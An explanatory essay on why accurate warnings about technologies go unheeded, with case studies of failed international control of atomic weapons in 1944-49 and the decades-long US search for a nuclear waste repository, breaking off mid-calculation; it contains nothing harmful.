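# Foreseen but unheeded technology problems: why accurate warnings often go without a response

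## Warnings, responses and how to tell which one failed

People gave clear, early and public warnings of some harms that new technologies later caused, including the nuclear arms race, the build-up of nuclear waste, the loss of privacy to computers and the debris in Earth's orbit. In January 1959, L.P. Hatch of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a committee of the United States Congress that after fifty years of handling nuclear waste wrongly it would be "entirely too late" to reconsider, according to testimony reprinted by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI). In 2026, the country still has no permanent place for the spent fuel from its power reactors.

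Cases like this have two competing explanations. The foresight may have been poorer than it looks in hindsight, because it was too vague, came too late, or didn't help anyone who wanted to act. Or it may have been good enough, but the people who could have acted had reasons not to. Poor foresight calls for better forecasting, while a failure to act on good foresight calls for different incentives and institutions. Which explanation is right also affects how we should treat present warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass death or an irreversible loss of human control.

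### Foresight failure and action failure

A warning is a public or official statement that a technology will cause a specified harm unless someone acts. A response is a measure that someone carries out to prevent or limit that harm, so an unenforced law does not count.

It helps to judge warnings separately from responses, as research on preventing wars already does. *Early Warning of Armed Conflict* counts a warning as early if it leaves time to attempt prevention, even when nobody makes the attempt. It puts the desirable notice for most conflicts at one to six months. Warnings about technology often come decades ahead, which gives governments more time to act or delay.

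The same field uses the term "warning-response gap" to describe how late or inadequate a response to a credible warning is. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) is an early treatment of the subject. The gap has not closed since; according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response*, even robust early warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

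A gap can result from foresight failure or action failure. In a foresight failure, people do not act because the warning was wrong, vague or late, or did not suggest a remedy. In an action failure, those who could act knew of an accurate warning but did not act on it. A false alarm is a separate case, a warning of a harm that would not have happened even without a response, so ignoring it does no harm.

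A warning can go without a response because the warning itself was flawed, not only because political will was weak. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) argues that writers on conflict prevention have blamed political will and treated the warning as unproblematic. The same criticism may apply to technology, where the people who tell the story afterwards are often the people who gave the warning.

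### Four stages between a warning and an averted harm

For a warning to avert a harm, it must be accurate, decision-makers must believe it, they must then adopt a measure that would work, and somebody must carry the measure out. Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning about War* treats warnings as attempts to persuade and distinguishes warnings that officials ignore, warnings they disbelieve and warnings they accept without acting. The first two kinds fail at belief, since nobody believes a warning they have not noticed, and the third fails at adoption.

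The chain makes a simple model. Let *a* be the chance that the warning is accurate, *b* the chance that decision-makers believe it if it is accurate, *m* the chance that they adopt an adequate measure if they believe it, and *c* the chance that someone carries the measure out once it is adopted. The chance of success is then

P = a × b × m × c

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 warnings are accurate (a rate of 0.9), decision-makers believe 720 of those (0.8), 144 of the believed warnings lead them to adopt a measure (0.2), and someone carries out the measure in 72 cases (0.5). The overall success rate is the product of the four rates, 0.072, or about 7%. Of the 928 warnings that fail, 100 were wrong, and 576 were accurate and believed but did not lead to a measure.

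| Change to the invented numbers | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Accuracy rises from 0.9 to 1 | 0.080 |
| Belief rises from 0.8 to 1 | 0.090 |
| Adoption rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.144 |
| Carrying out rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.144 |

Perfect accuracy adds less than one percentage point to the overall probability, while doubling the chance of adoption doubles it. Improving a stage with probability *p* can raise the overall probability by a factor of at most 1/*p*, so the least likely stage has the most room for improvement. But doubling the chance that a legislature acts may be far harder than refining a forecast, and the model doesn't include the effort or expense of either.

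Political scientists have argued over this kind of arithmetic. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used it in *Implementation*, their book on a troubled federal programme in Oakland, California. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the book, they argued that every programme needs a series of clearances, and that its chance of success falls sharply as their number grows, even under nearly ideal conditions. Alexander (1989) replied in *Improbable Implementation* that the result depends on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case. The numbers above have no empirical basis either. The 0.9 for accuracy may well be too high, since cases chosen because they ended badly make warnings look more accurate than they usually are.

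The most serious mistake a reader can make with this model is to treat its stages as independent. A vague warning is harder to believe and gives legislators nothing definite to vote for, so the quality of a warning also affects the later stages. Suppose a sharper warning raises accuracy to 1, belief from 0.8 to 0.9, and adoption from 0.2 to 0.3. The chance of success becomes 0.135, almost as high as when adoption was doubled. In this example, better foresight greatly improves the chance of success, almost entirely through its effect on what other people do.

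A second distortion is that the chain allows only one attempt, whereas supporters of a measure can try again. If each attempt at adoption has a 0.2 chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 0.67. Real attempts are not independent, because the same opponents may win every time, or they may tire. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, found an example of opponents tiring among ten pieces of American environmental legislation from the 1970s. In 1976 a House committee killed strip-mining bills despite general support in Congress. By the fourth attempt the mining industry had come to see a law as inevitable, and a bill passed in 1977 with the administration's support, after major concessions to the industry. Repeated attempts take years, though, and with some technologies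 the harm accumulates in the meantime.

### Five questions about a warning

The model treats each warning as either accurate or inaccurate, but hardly any real warnings are that simple. If a surveyor tells a homeowner that the roof will leak, anyone checking that warning later would want to know five things.

1. Was the harm right? Water did or did not come in.
2. Was the mechanism right? If the surveyor blamed the tiles and the fault lay in the gutter, the owner may have paid for the wrong repair.
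3. Was the timing right? A leak forecast for next winter that comes fifteen years later gives the owner fourteen dry winters in which to stop listening.
4. Was the scale right? A damp patch and a fallen ceiling justify very different bills.
5. Did the warning name a workable remedy, one that the owner could have bought at the time?

When a warning does well on the first question and badly on the rest, it is wrong to say simply that people "knew". The fifth question, about a remedy, is the easiest to overlook. A person may foresee a harm perfectly but give those in charge no way to act on it, so a warning that proposes no remedy counts as a foresight failure. An article from the World Economic Forum (2021) advises proposing a solution together with the problem, and preferring small, concrete ideas to a grand one.

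The answers can be mixed. The committee that heard Hatch believed the warning about the harm but saw in it no reason to slow down. Its summary of the hearings, *Industrial Radioactive Waste Disposal* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1959), accepted that nobody had yet solved the final disposal of high-level waste, the intensely radioactive waste from reprocessing spent reactor fuel. The committee had a remedy in outline, turning the liquid into solids and storing them in salt formations, but this needed at least several years of testing. It still concluded that nothing inherent in the problem "need retard" the nuclear industry, provided that a bold research programme went ahead.

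### Why people who believe a warning may still not act

Adoption got the lowest of the invented numbers, and political theory offers several reasons why it might deserve it. One is the collective action problem: a situation in which all gain if all act, but each does better by leaving the cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours who own it can manage the job, because each sees that if he fails to do his part the project collapses. A thousand owners cannot. Each can reason that if the others dig, the meadow will be dry anyway, and that if they do not, one more ditch will make no difference. Everybody stays at home and the meadow stays wet. (The encyclopedia uses "collective action problem" somewhat more broadly and calls this version the free rider problem.)

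A coordination problem looks similar but has a different solution. If two friends agree to meet "at the cathedral" but go to different cathedrals, they want the same thing and lack only information. A warning can help them by supplying information, but it helps the thousand owners much less, because they already know that the meadow is wet.

Harms that fall on later generations can be even harder to address. With climate change, according to the encyclopedia, old and rich people now alive pass most of the harm from their emissions on to people who are younger, poorer or not yet born. The old and rich would not be better off if they all cut their emissions, so even the mutual gain that defines a collective action problem is missing. Waste that stays dangerous for centuries poses the same problem.

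Another obstacle is the veto point, which is any person, body or stage of decision that can block a measure alone. If a new roof on a block of flats needs every owner's signature, for example, a single owner can prevent it. The term owes much to *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut, 1990), which compares health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland. Leading private doctors in all three countries opposed the growth of government insurance, but the strength of their lobby did not decide the outcome. Swedish doctors lost the most, even though they were scarcer than their French and Swiss colleagues and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association. By 1970 Sweden had national health insurance and regulated fees, and had put all hospital doctors on salary. France had insurance and fee controls, and Switzerland had failed to enact national insurance.

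Immergut argues that opponents need a point in the political process where they can block a measure. The Swedish government had secure parliamentary majorities that it could count on to confirm its decisions. French governments of the period often lacked such majorities, so doctors with friends in parliament could extract concessions there. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed.

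Veto points can also make a measure unlikely to be adopted even when hardly anyone opposes it. If it needs approval from ten bodies, and each independently has an 85% chance of approving it, the chance that all ten do is about 20%.

A measure may also impose its costs on a few people and spread its benefits over many. Suppose a town considers making a bar close at midnight. The rule would cost the owner $50,000 a year, and the quiet would be worth $10 a year to each of 10,000 residents, so the town as a whole would gain $50,000 a year. But no resident will spend an evening at a council meeting for $10, while the owner will bring a lawyer to argue against the rule.

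Zeckhauser's ten bills include a real case of this, a tax on lead that the US government proposed in 1970. The tax would have given everybody cleaner air, but its costs would have fallen on the oil and lead industries, most heavily on small refiners and lead manufacturers. The bill died in committee after the oil industry gave assurances that it would reduce the lead in petrol. Every bill in the group that passed had compensated the losers, phased in the rules or left it unclear who would bear the cost. Zeckhauser illustrates the last method with firms that will lobby only against an expected loss of $100,000 or more. A firm that is certain to lose $200,000 will lobby, but three firms that each face a one-in-three chance of that loss will not, because each has an expected loss of only about $67,000.

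Coglianese, writing about the economist George Stigler's theory of regulation, adds that ordinary voters have little reason even to learn what a proposal would do, so they seldom punish politicians who vote against their interests. Still, measures with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits sometimes pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson put them in their own category, "entrepreneurial" politics, in the typology that The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) describes. The name fits because such measures usually need someone to take up the cause of people who are not paying attention.

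Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, uses American environmental law to argue that theories of collective action are "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". These theories predict that citizens who each want slightly cleaner air will lose to a small number of well-organised companies, yet Congress passed strict laws that forced firms to spend enormous sums on pollution control. Melnick gives much of the credit to campaigners who followed the example of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. They labelled votes in Congress as good or bad for the environment, and the threat that voters might notice put pressure on members without the campaigners having to organise the public. Even so, Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every session of the 1980s but did not pass them until 1990.

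## The atomic bomb: the failure of international control, 1944 to 1949

The first official warnings of a nuclear arms race came before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who knew of the secret American and British project to build one, met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and to open negotiations on controlling atomic energy. In the years between these meetings and the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, governments seriously discussed giving an international body ownership of the world's uranium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces these proposals and examines why none of them succeeded.

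### From Bohr's warning to the United Nations

In a memorandum of July 1944, Bohr predicted an arms race and argued that only international control could prevent it. Countries would have to exchange information fully and give each other some "guarantee of common security". He did not say how inspection would work, who would hold the raw materials or what would happen to existing bombs. Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt took up the idea. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

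In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, sent a memo to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years, that the United States could not corner the raw materials, and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They proposed sharing scientific information, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, gave similar warnings in the Jeffries Report of November 1944 and the Franck Report of June 1945. Many of them said that there was no "atomic secret" to keep and that the Soviets would have a bomb within a few years.

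Stimson changed position repeatedly. In December 1944 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its domestic rule in exchange for atomic information. By July 1945 he thought the United States should force liberalisation before cooperating. In September he dropped the demand for liberalisation and proposed a covenant under which the Soviets would not build a bomb, while the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use its own bombs. He had not worked out any safeguards, and some colleagues who heard his proposal thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

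Few people could discuss any of this before August 1945, because the bomb was secret. After Hiroshima, atomic scientists organised and lobbied in Washington, and in December the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, which appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The board's most influential physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. He taught the other members how atomic energy worked and drafted much of their report.

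### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, rejected the obvious remedy of banning atomic weapons and sending out inspectors, because building a power reactor and building a bomb involve many of the same steps. An inspector at a legal plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product. A single plant for separating the explosive form of uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. The board doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work, or that people who only policed the field would recognise a new method of production.

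The report instead proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling it would limit every later step. The authority would also survey the world for more deposits, run the mines and refineries, and own all the plants that made material suitable for bombs. It would do the research on atomic explosives so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. Under licence, they could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which was uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope that was supposed to make it useless in a bomb.

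Ownership made violations much easier to recognise. If the Authority alone could legally mine uranium, anyone else's mine was a "red light", and nobody had to prove what the ore was for. The same applied to separation plants and plutonium reactors. The board estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from a licensed power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons.

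A country might also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the board did not think guards could stop it. The board therefore wanted the plants and stockpiles spread among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar facilities within reach. The scheme could not guarantee against atomic war, but it would give everyone time to react before one began.

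Two technical assumptions proved weak. The first was that denaturing would provide safety, which people questioned almost immediately. A State Department press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), records that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, called scientists together in April to consider how much safety it offered. The board had admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with a large effort. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea highly speculative and misguided, and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. The second assumption was that rich uranium ore was rare. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that it had turned out to be more abundant by the 1950s, which made control of all the mines unworkable.

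### What Baruch and Gromyko proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the new commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He presented his own version on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (speech reprinted in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

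Baruch kept the Authority but changed its terms. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. Normally, any of the council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, can block a substantive decision alone. Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he moved mining and refining from the Authority to private industry, although Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, describes the Authority as still owning the mines.

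Baruch and his delegation focused on the veto, which probably mattered very little. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they thought necessary, including by declaring war, whether or not the Security Council approved. Acheson made a similar criticism. But once Baruch had told the American public that the veto was important, he could not easily compromise on it.

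Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which covered weapons based on atomic energy. Countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would then punish violators under its own laws, and two committees would work under the Security Council, with the veto intact. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, Gromyko asked why nations should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy should be used only to benefit mankind. Historians believe that Moscow did not expect the United States to accept the draft.

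At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood the abstentions as an effective veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

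### The order-of-steps problem

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but they disagreed about who should give up an advantage first. The United States had bombs and the factories to make more, while the Soviet Union had secrecy. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium reserves. Baruch was asking them to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue.

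If a deal on Baruch's terms had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have had a survey of Soviet resources and would still have had their bombs. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about what might follow, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

If Gromyko's plan had collapsed halfway through, the United States would have been exposed instead. It would already have destroyed its bombs, which it relied on to offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe, and it would have had no reliable way to detect the bomb program that the Soviets were secretly running.

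Baruch made this imbalance worse, but it was already present in the plan by Barnard and colleagues. They had assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. They left the timetable to future negotiators, arguing that it affected whether countries would accept the plan, not whether the plan would work.

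A table with invented values shows why each side could prefer its own order. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Either plan, completed | 3 | 3 |
| No agreement, and an arms race | 1 | 1 |
| Baruch's order, abandoned halfway | 2 | −3 |
| Gromyko's order, abandoned halfway | −3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that both sides complete the plan once they start. The side that goes first can expect 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3, which is better than an arms race only if *p* is more than two-thirds. The side that goes second can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, which is always better than an arms race. So each government could sincerely support its own plan however little it trusted the other, and still reject the rival plan unless it thought the chance of success was more than two-thirds.

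These thresholds depend on how long American officials expect their monopoly to last. If they expect twenty years, they might value having no agreement at perhaps 2.5 instead of 1. They would then accept Gromyko's order only if *p* were above about 92%, and even Baruch's order only if *p* were above 50%. Overestimating how long the Soviets would need to get the bomb could therefore weaken support for control even among people who fully accepted that an arms race was coming.

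In November 1945, Bush proposed dividing the exchange into small steps so that neither side would ever risk much. Countries would first share basic science, then open their facilities to inspection while gradually exchanging more sensitive information, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. But small steps help only if each side gives up about as much as the other at each step, and the United States would still give up its bombs last. The Soviets also could not take back the locations of their mines and plants once a survey had revealed them to the Americans.

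Zaidi and Dafoe describe a further obstacle, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other. They write that it is hard to imagine any scheme in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

### How good was the foresight?

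The warnings correctly predicted the main harm, an arms race. An American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. The two superpowers together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The early warnings described the race only in general terms, so it is harder to judge how well they predicted its scale. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Many people in 1945 and 1946 also expected that any future major war would be an atomic one that wiped out cities, but the Cold War ended without such a war.

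The scientists were also mostly right about how the Soviet Union would get the bomb. The basic science was already public, as they kept saying, and the Soviet Union had the industry and the motive to use it. Spies sped up the Soviet work, and so did the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project that the American government published days after Hiroshima. Groves supported its release because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could say about it in public. He also believed, wrongly, that the report would be of little use to the Soviets. Their secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation.

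Forecasts of the date varied far more.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Others could catch up within four years | By late 1948 |
| Many project scientists, 1944 and 1945 | A Soviet bomb within a few years | Late 1940s |
| Groves, from November 1945 | Usually twenty years | About 1965 |
| American "Pincher" war plan | Monopoly most probably lasts until 1956 | 1956 |
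| Soviet test | | August 1949 |

Bush and Conant's forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was off by about a year, and Groves's was off by about sixteen. Williams gives Groves's range as one to two decades, but even the lower end would have been six years too late. In March 1946, Acheson's committee, whose members included Bush, Conant and Groves, wrote that it seriously doubted whether any country other than Britain or Canada could manage an intensive five-year programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years later.

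Groves based his forecast on a low opinion of Soviet industry and on a secret effort to buy up the world's rich uranium ore. He compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. Secrecy made his forecast very difficult to challenge, because listeners assumed the man with the most classified information knew best, and he could dismiss critics as ignorant. Security rules also stifled those who disagreed with him, including Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. Of the four stages between a warning and an averted harm, the failure came at belief, since the government received the accurate estimate but did not believe it.

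The warnings were weakest on remedies. Bohr offered a principle, and Bush and Conant offered little more than inspections and the exchange of science. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was far more detailed, but it relied on denaturing and on ore being scarce, and it postponed the question of who would disarm when. Even leaders who fully believed the warnings in 1946 would not have had a plan that both governments could safely start. The lack of such a plan was a failure of foresight, even though the prediction of an arms race was correct.

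### Why control failed

One explanation is that Stalin wanted the bomb and no treaty would have stopped him. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building one, he opposed foreign inspectors, and he did not seem to fear an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or desirable. If Gromyko was right, the order of steps mattered less than it seems, because Stalin would have preferred an arms race even to a completed agreement.

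Another explanation gives more weight to the terms the United States offered. Many American officials saw the bomb as a diplomatic advantage and a defence for Western Europe. Williams quotes Baruch as coming to think that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". His team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected to stay ahead for decades. Oppenheimer blamed both governments. In 1948 he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer", but he thought the Baruch Plan had been "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to Summerscales.

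Secrecy and domestic politics damaged the American effort too. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 turned many people against sharing anything with Moscow. Secretary of State James Byrnes had left powerful members of Congress out of his atomic diplomacy in 1945, and they took offense and undermined it. Scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time to think about international control. Politicians also received conflicting signals from the public. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, but 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

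Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. Success would have needed a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor, military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union, or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. Their conclusion seems right about the United Nations talks of 1946, because by then the Soviets were committed to building a bomb and the Americans were unwilling to give theirs up.

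The case is weaker for 1944, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies and Bohr wanted to approach Moscow before the bomb existed. Nobody tried his suggestion. It might well have failed, since Stalin was no more trusting then, but the later collapse of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence either way.

Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about generalising from a single case, especially since one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how people formed beliefs and made decisions, instead of treating the final failure as the main evidence. They also had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American one.

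### How nuclear technology differs from AI

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case partly for its bearing on AI, and they list several reasons why the analogy is poor.

| | Nuclear technology, 1943 to 1951 | AI, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Heavily guarded, though the basic science was widely known | More international, widely held and public |
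| Economic use | Unclear value, with few sites | Already a major technology, with lower barriers to entry |
| Visibility of the danger | Fairly easy to understand | Accident risks that are subtle, dependent on theory or fantastic-seeming |
| Accident risk | Probably easier to manage | Harder, because AI systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Tests and missile deployments are visible from outside, and the supply chain is easier to control | Harder |
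| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can retaliate after a first strike | No obvious plateau |

The political setting also differed. In 1946 people had just lived through a catastrophic war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities. A future technology may not cause comparable visible harm before governments try to control it. However, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers were in much less zero-sum competition than the United States and the Soviet Union had been, and knew more about each other.

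Most of these differences suggest that AI would be harder to control than the bomb was, which should worry supporters of international control of AI, because international control of the bomb failed. But AI is also a more open technology, which should make mistaken forecasts easier to correct. In the 1940s, secrecy did a great deal of harm by protecting Groves's forecast from criticism.

### The agency and the treaty that followed

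In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share some nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. Disarmament became a distant aim. The proposal led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Summerscales describes as a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority. The agency regulates and inspects but does not own the world's nuclear materials, although the Acheson-Lilienthal board had concluded that inspection without ownership could not give adequate security.

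The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added a legal barrier. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire such weapons. Both before and after the treaty, some countries used peaceful nuclear assistance as a step towards a bomb. Summerscales gives France, India and Pakistan as examples. France is one of the five recognised states, while India and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

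Neither measure stopped the race between the superpowers, which had produced well over 50,000 weapons by the mid-1980s. In 2005 Williams counted 27,000 in the hands of eight countries, or nine with North Korea. Soviet leaders went on resisting foreign inspectors for decades. The deadlock eased as satellites, seismic instruments and air sampling allowed countries to monitor their rivals' nuclear activity without first being let in.

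## Nuclear waste: seventy years without a United States repository, 1955 to 2026

The American reactors that made plutonium for nuclear weapons also produced waste, and nobody had a permanent place to put it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme and also promoted nuclear power, kept the most dangerous liquids in underground tanks. In 1955 it had the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on disposal, which two years later recommended burying the waste in salt deposits. Since then the federal government has picked two sites for the permanent disposal of high-level waste or spent fuel in a geologic repository, a mined facility deep underground, but it has opened neither.

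### How long the waste stays dangerous

Spent fuel is a mixture of substances that decay at very different rates. If a substance has a half-life of *T* years, the fraction left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). Caesium-137, which gives off much of the penetrating radiation in the first few centuries, has a half-life of about 30 years, so only about a millionth of it is left after 600 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 98% of it is left after 600 years and about 75% after 10,000 years. Plutonium harms people mainly when they inhale or swallow it, so a repository has to keep groundwater from carrying it to the surface, and has to do so for far longer than any government has lasted.

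Hatch, the Brookhaven scientist, warned Congress in January 1959 of a problem lasting "600 or a thousand years", according to testimony that EESI reprinted. That timescale fits caesium better than plutonium, which stays dangerous far longer. At the time, the nuclear industry expected to reprocess its spent fuel and remove the plutonium, but commercial reprocessing in the United States ended in the 1970s, so the plutonium has stayed in the fuel. The warning therefore understated how long the danger would last, and the safety standard the government eventually wrote for its proposed repository covers a million years.

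### 1955 to 1972: good advice and a bad site

The geologist Harry Hess chaired the committee that wrote the National Academy of Sciences' *The Disposal of Radioactive Waste on Land* (1957). According to Walker's *An "Atomic Garbage Dump" for Kansas*, the committee favoured salt deposits because they are dry, liquids do not pass through them, and the salt slowly flows under pressure and closes cracks. They are also common, cheap to mine and mostly in places with few earthquakes. The committee asked for research on the remaining uncertainties, and the AEC began experiments in a Kansas salt mine in 1959.

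The outline of a remedy therefore already existed when Hatch testified. His fifty years ended in 2009, a year before the government gave up on its only candidate site.

Part of the warning was too gloomy, though. Spent fuel is solid and its owners can still move it, whereas Hatch thought that by then nothing could be done. The liquid waste from the weapons programme has come closer to what Hatch feared. Dozens of the old tanks at Hanford, in Washington State, have leaked. According to *Nuclear Waste*, a report from GAO, the congressional audit office, the cleanup of the government's nuclear sites could last until 2100 and cost up to $840 billion.

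In 1966 another Academy committee, which the AEC had asked to review waste research at its four main plants, criticised the plants themselves. Idaho National Laboratory's *A Question of Mission* reports that the committee found each plant using its own standards and definitions of high-level waste, and thought all four were on geologically poor sites. The committee suggested starting again in places chosen for their geology. The AEC did not publish the report. Senator Frank Church of Idaho, where one of the plants was located, said it had been suppressed, obtained a copy and printed it in the *Congressional Record*. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, replied that the committee had gone beyond its task.

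Seaborg had some grounds for this. The committee had not visited Hanford or the Idaho plant before it reported, and when it later examined both, it told the AEC that neither was creating a hazard. But people in Idaho had just learned that the plant was burying waste containing plutonium, and the hidden report made them trust the AEC less. In June 1970 the AEC promised Church that it would move the waste out of Idaho to a permanent site, which it hoped to open within a decade.

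The Atomic Energy Commission already had a site in mind. Between 1965 and 1968, researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory had lowered canisters of highly radioactive fuel into the floor of a disused salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, about 1,000 feet underground. They measured how heat and radiation affected the salt, and in early 1970 they reported that they had resolved most of the major technical problems. The tests were good evidence about salt in general, but much weaker evidence about whether water could get into that particular mine. William Hambleton, the director of the Kansas Geological Survey, told the state's governor in April that only careful drilling could settle such questions.

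On 17 June 1970 an AEC official announced the tentative choice of Lyons at a press conference in Topeka. That day an Academy panel that included Hambleton was meeting in another Kansas town to discuss the unanswered questions. The AEC then asked Congress for $3.5 million for land and design work, the first part of a $25 million project, while the studies were still unfinished. Governor Robert Docking had been undecided, but came to fear that nobody could stop the project once Congress had funded it. Most people in Lyons, a town of about 4,500, seem to have wanted the repository and its jobs.

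The risk of water getting into the salt finally ruled out the Lyons site. In 1971 the head of a company that mined salt nearby said that the entrances to the two mines were only about 1,800 feet apart. The company had also pumped about 170,000 gallons of water into a well near Lyons in 1965 and never found out where it went. Old oil and gas wells gave water other ways in, and Hambleton compared the place to Swiss cheese. The state survey ranked Lyons the poorest of seven possible areas in Kansas, and by early 1972 the AEC had nearly given up on it.

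Walker blames the AEC's haste. The AEC wanted to keep its promise to Church, and it believed that nuclear power would stop growing unless the agency dealt with the waste. It knew about the neighbouring mine and the wells but took no concerted action to study them until the company raised the matter. It had accepted the warning and chosen a sensible remedy, but it had not done the local work that the remedy depended on.

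### 1982 to 1987: from a national search to one mountain

Congress tried again with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which on paper dealt with many of the usual obstacles to such a measure. Reactor owners would pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a Nuclear Waste Fund to cover disposal. In return, the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's waste, would begin taking their spent fuel by the end of January 1998. The department would study three sites in detail before choosing one. It would also look for a site for a second repository, which most people expected to be in the East, so that the West would not have to take all the waste. A state could veto a site within its borders, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override the veto.

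The fee was small for everyone who paid it. A reactor with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts that runs at full power 90% of the time produces

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 7.884 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

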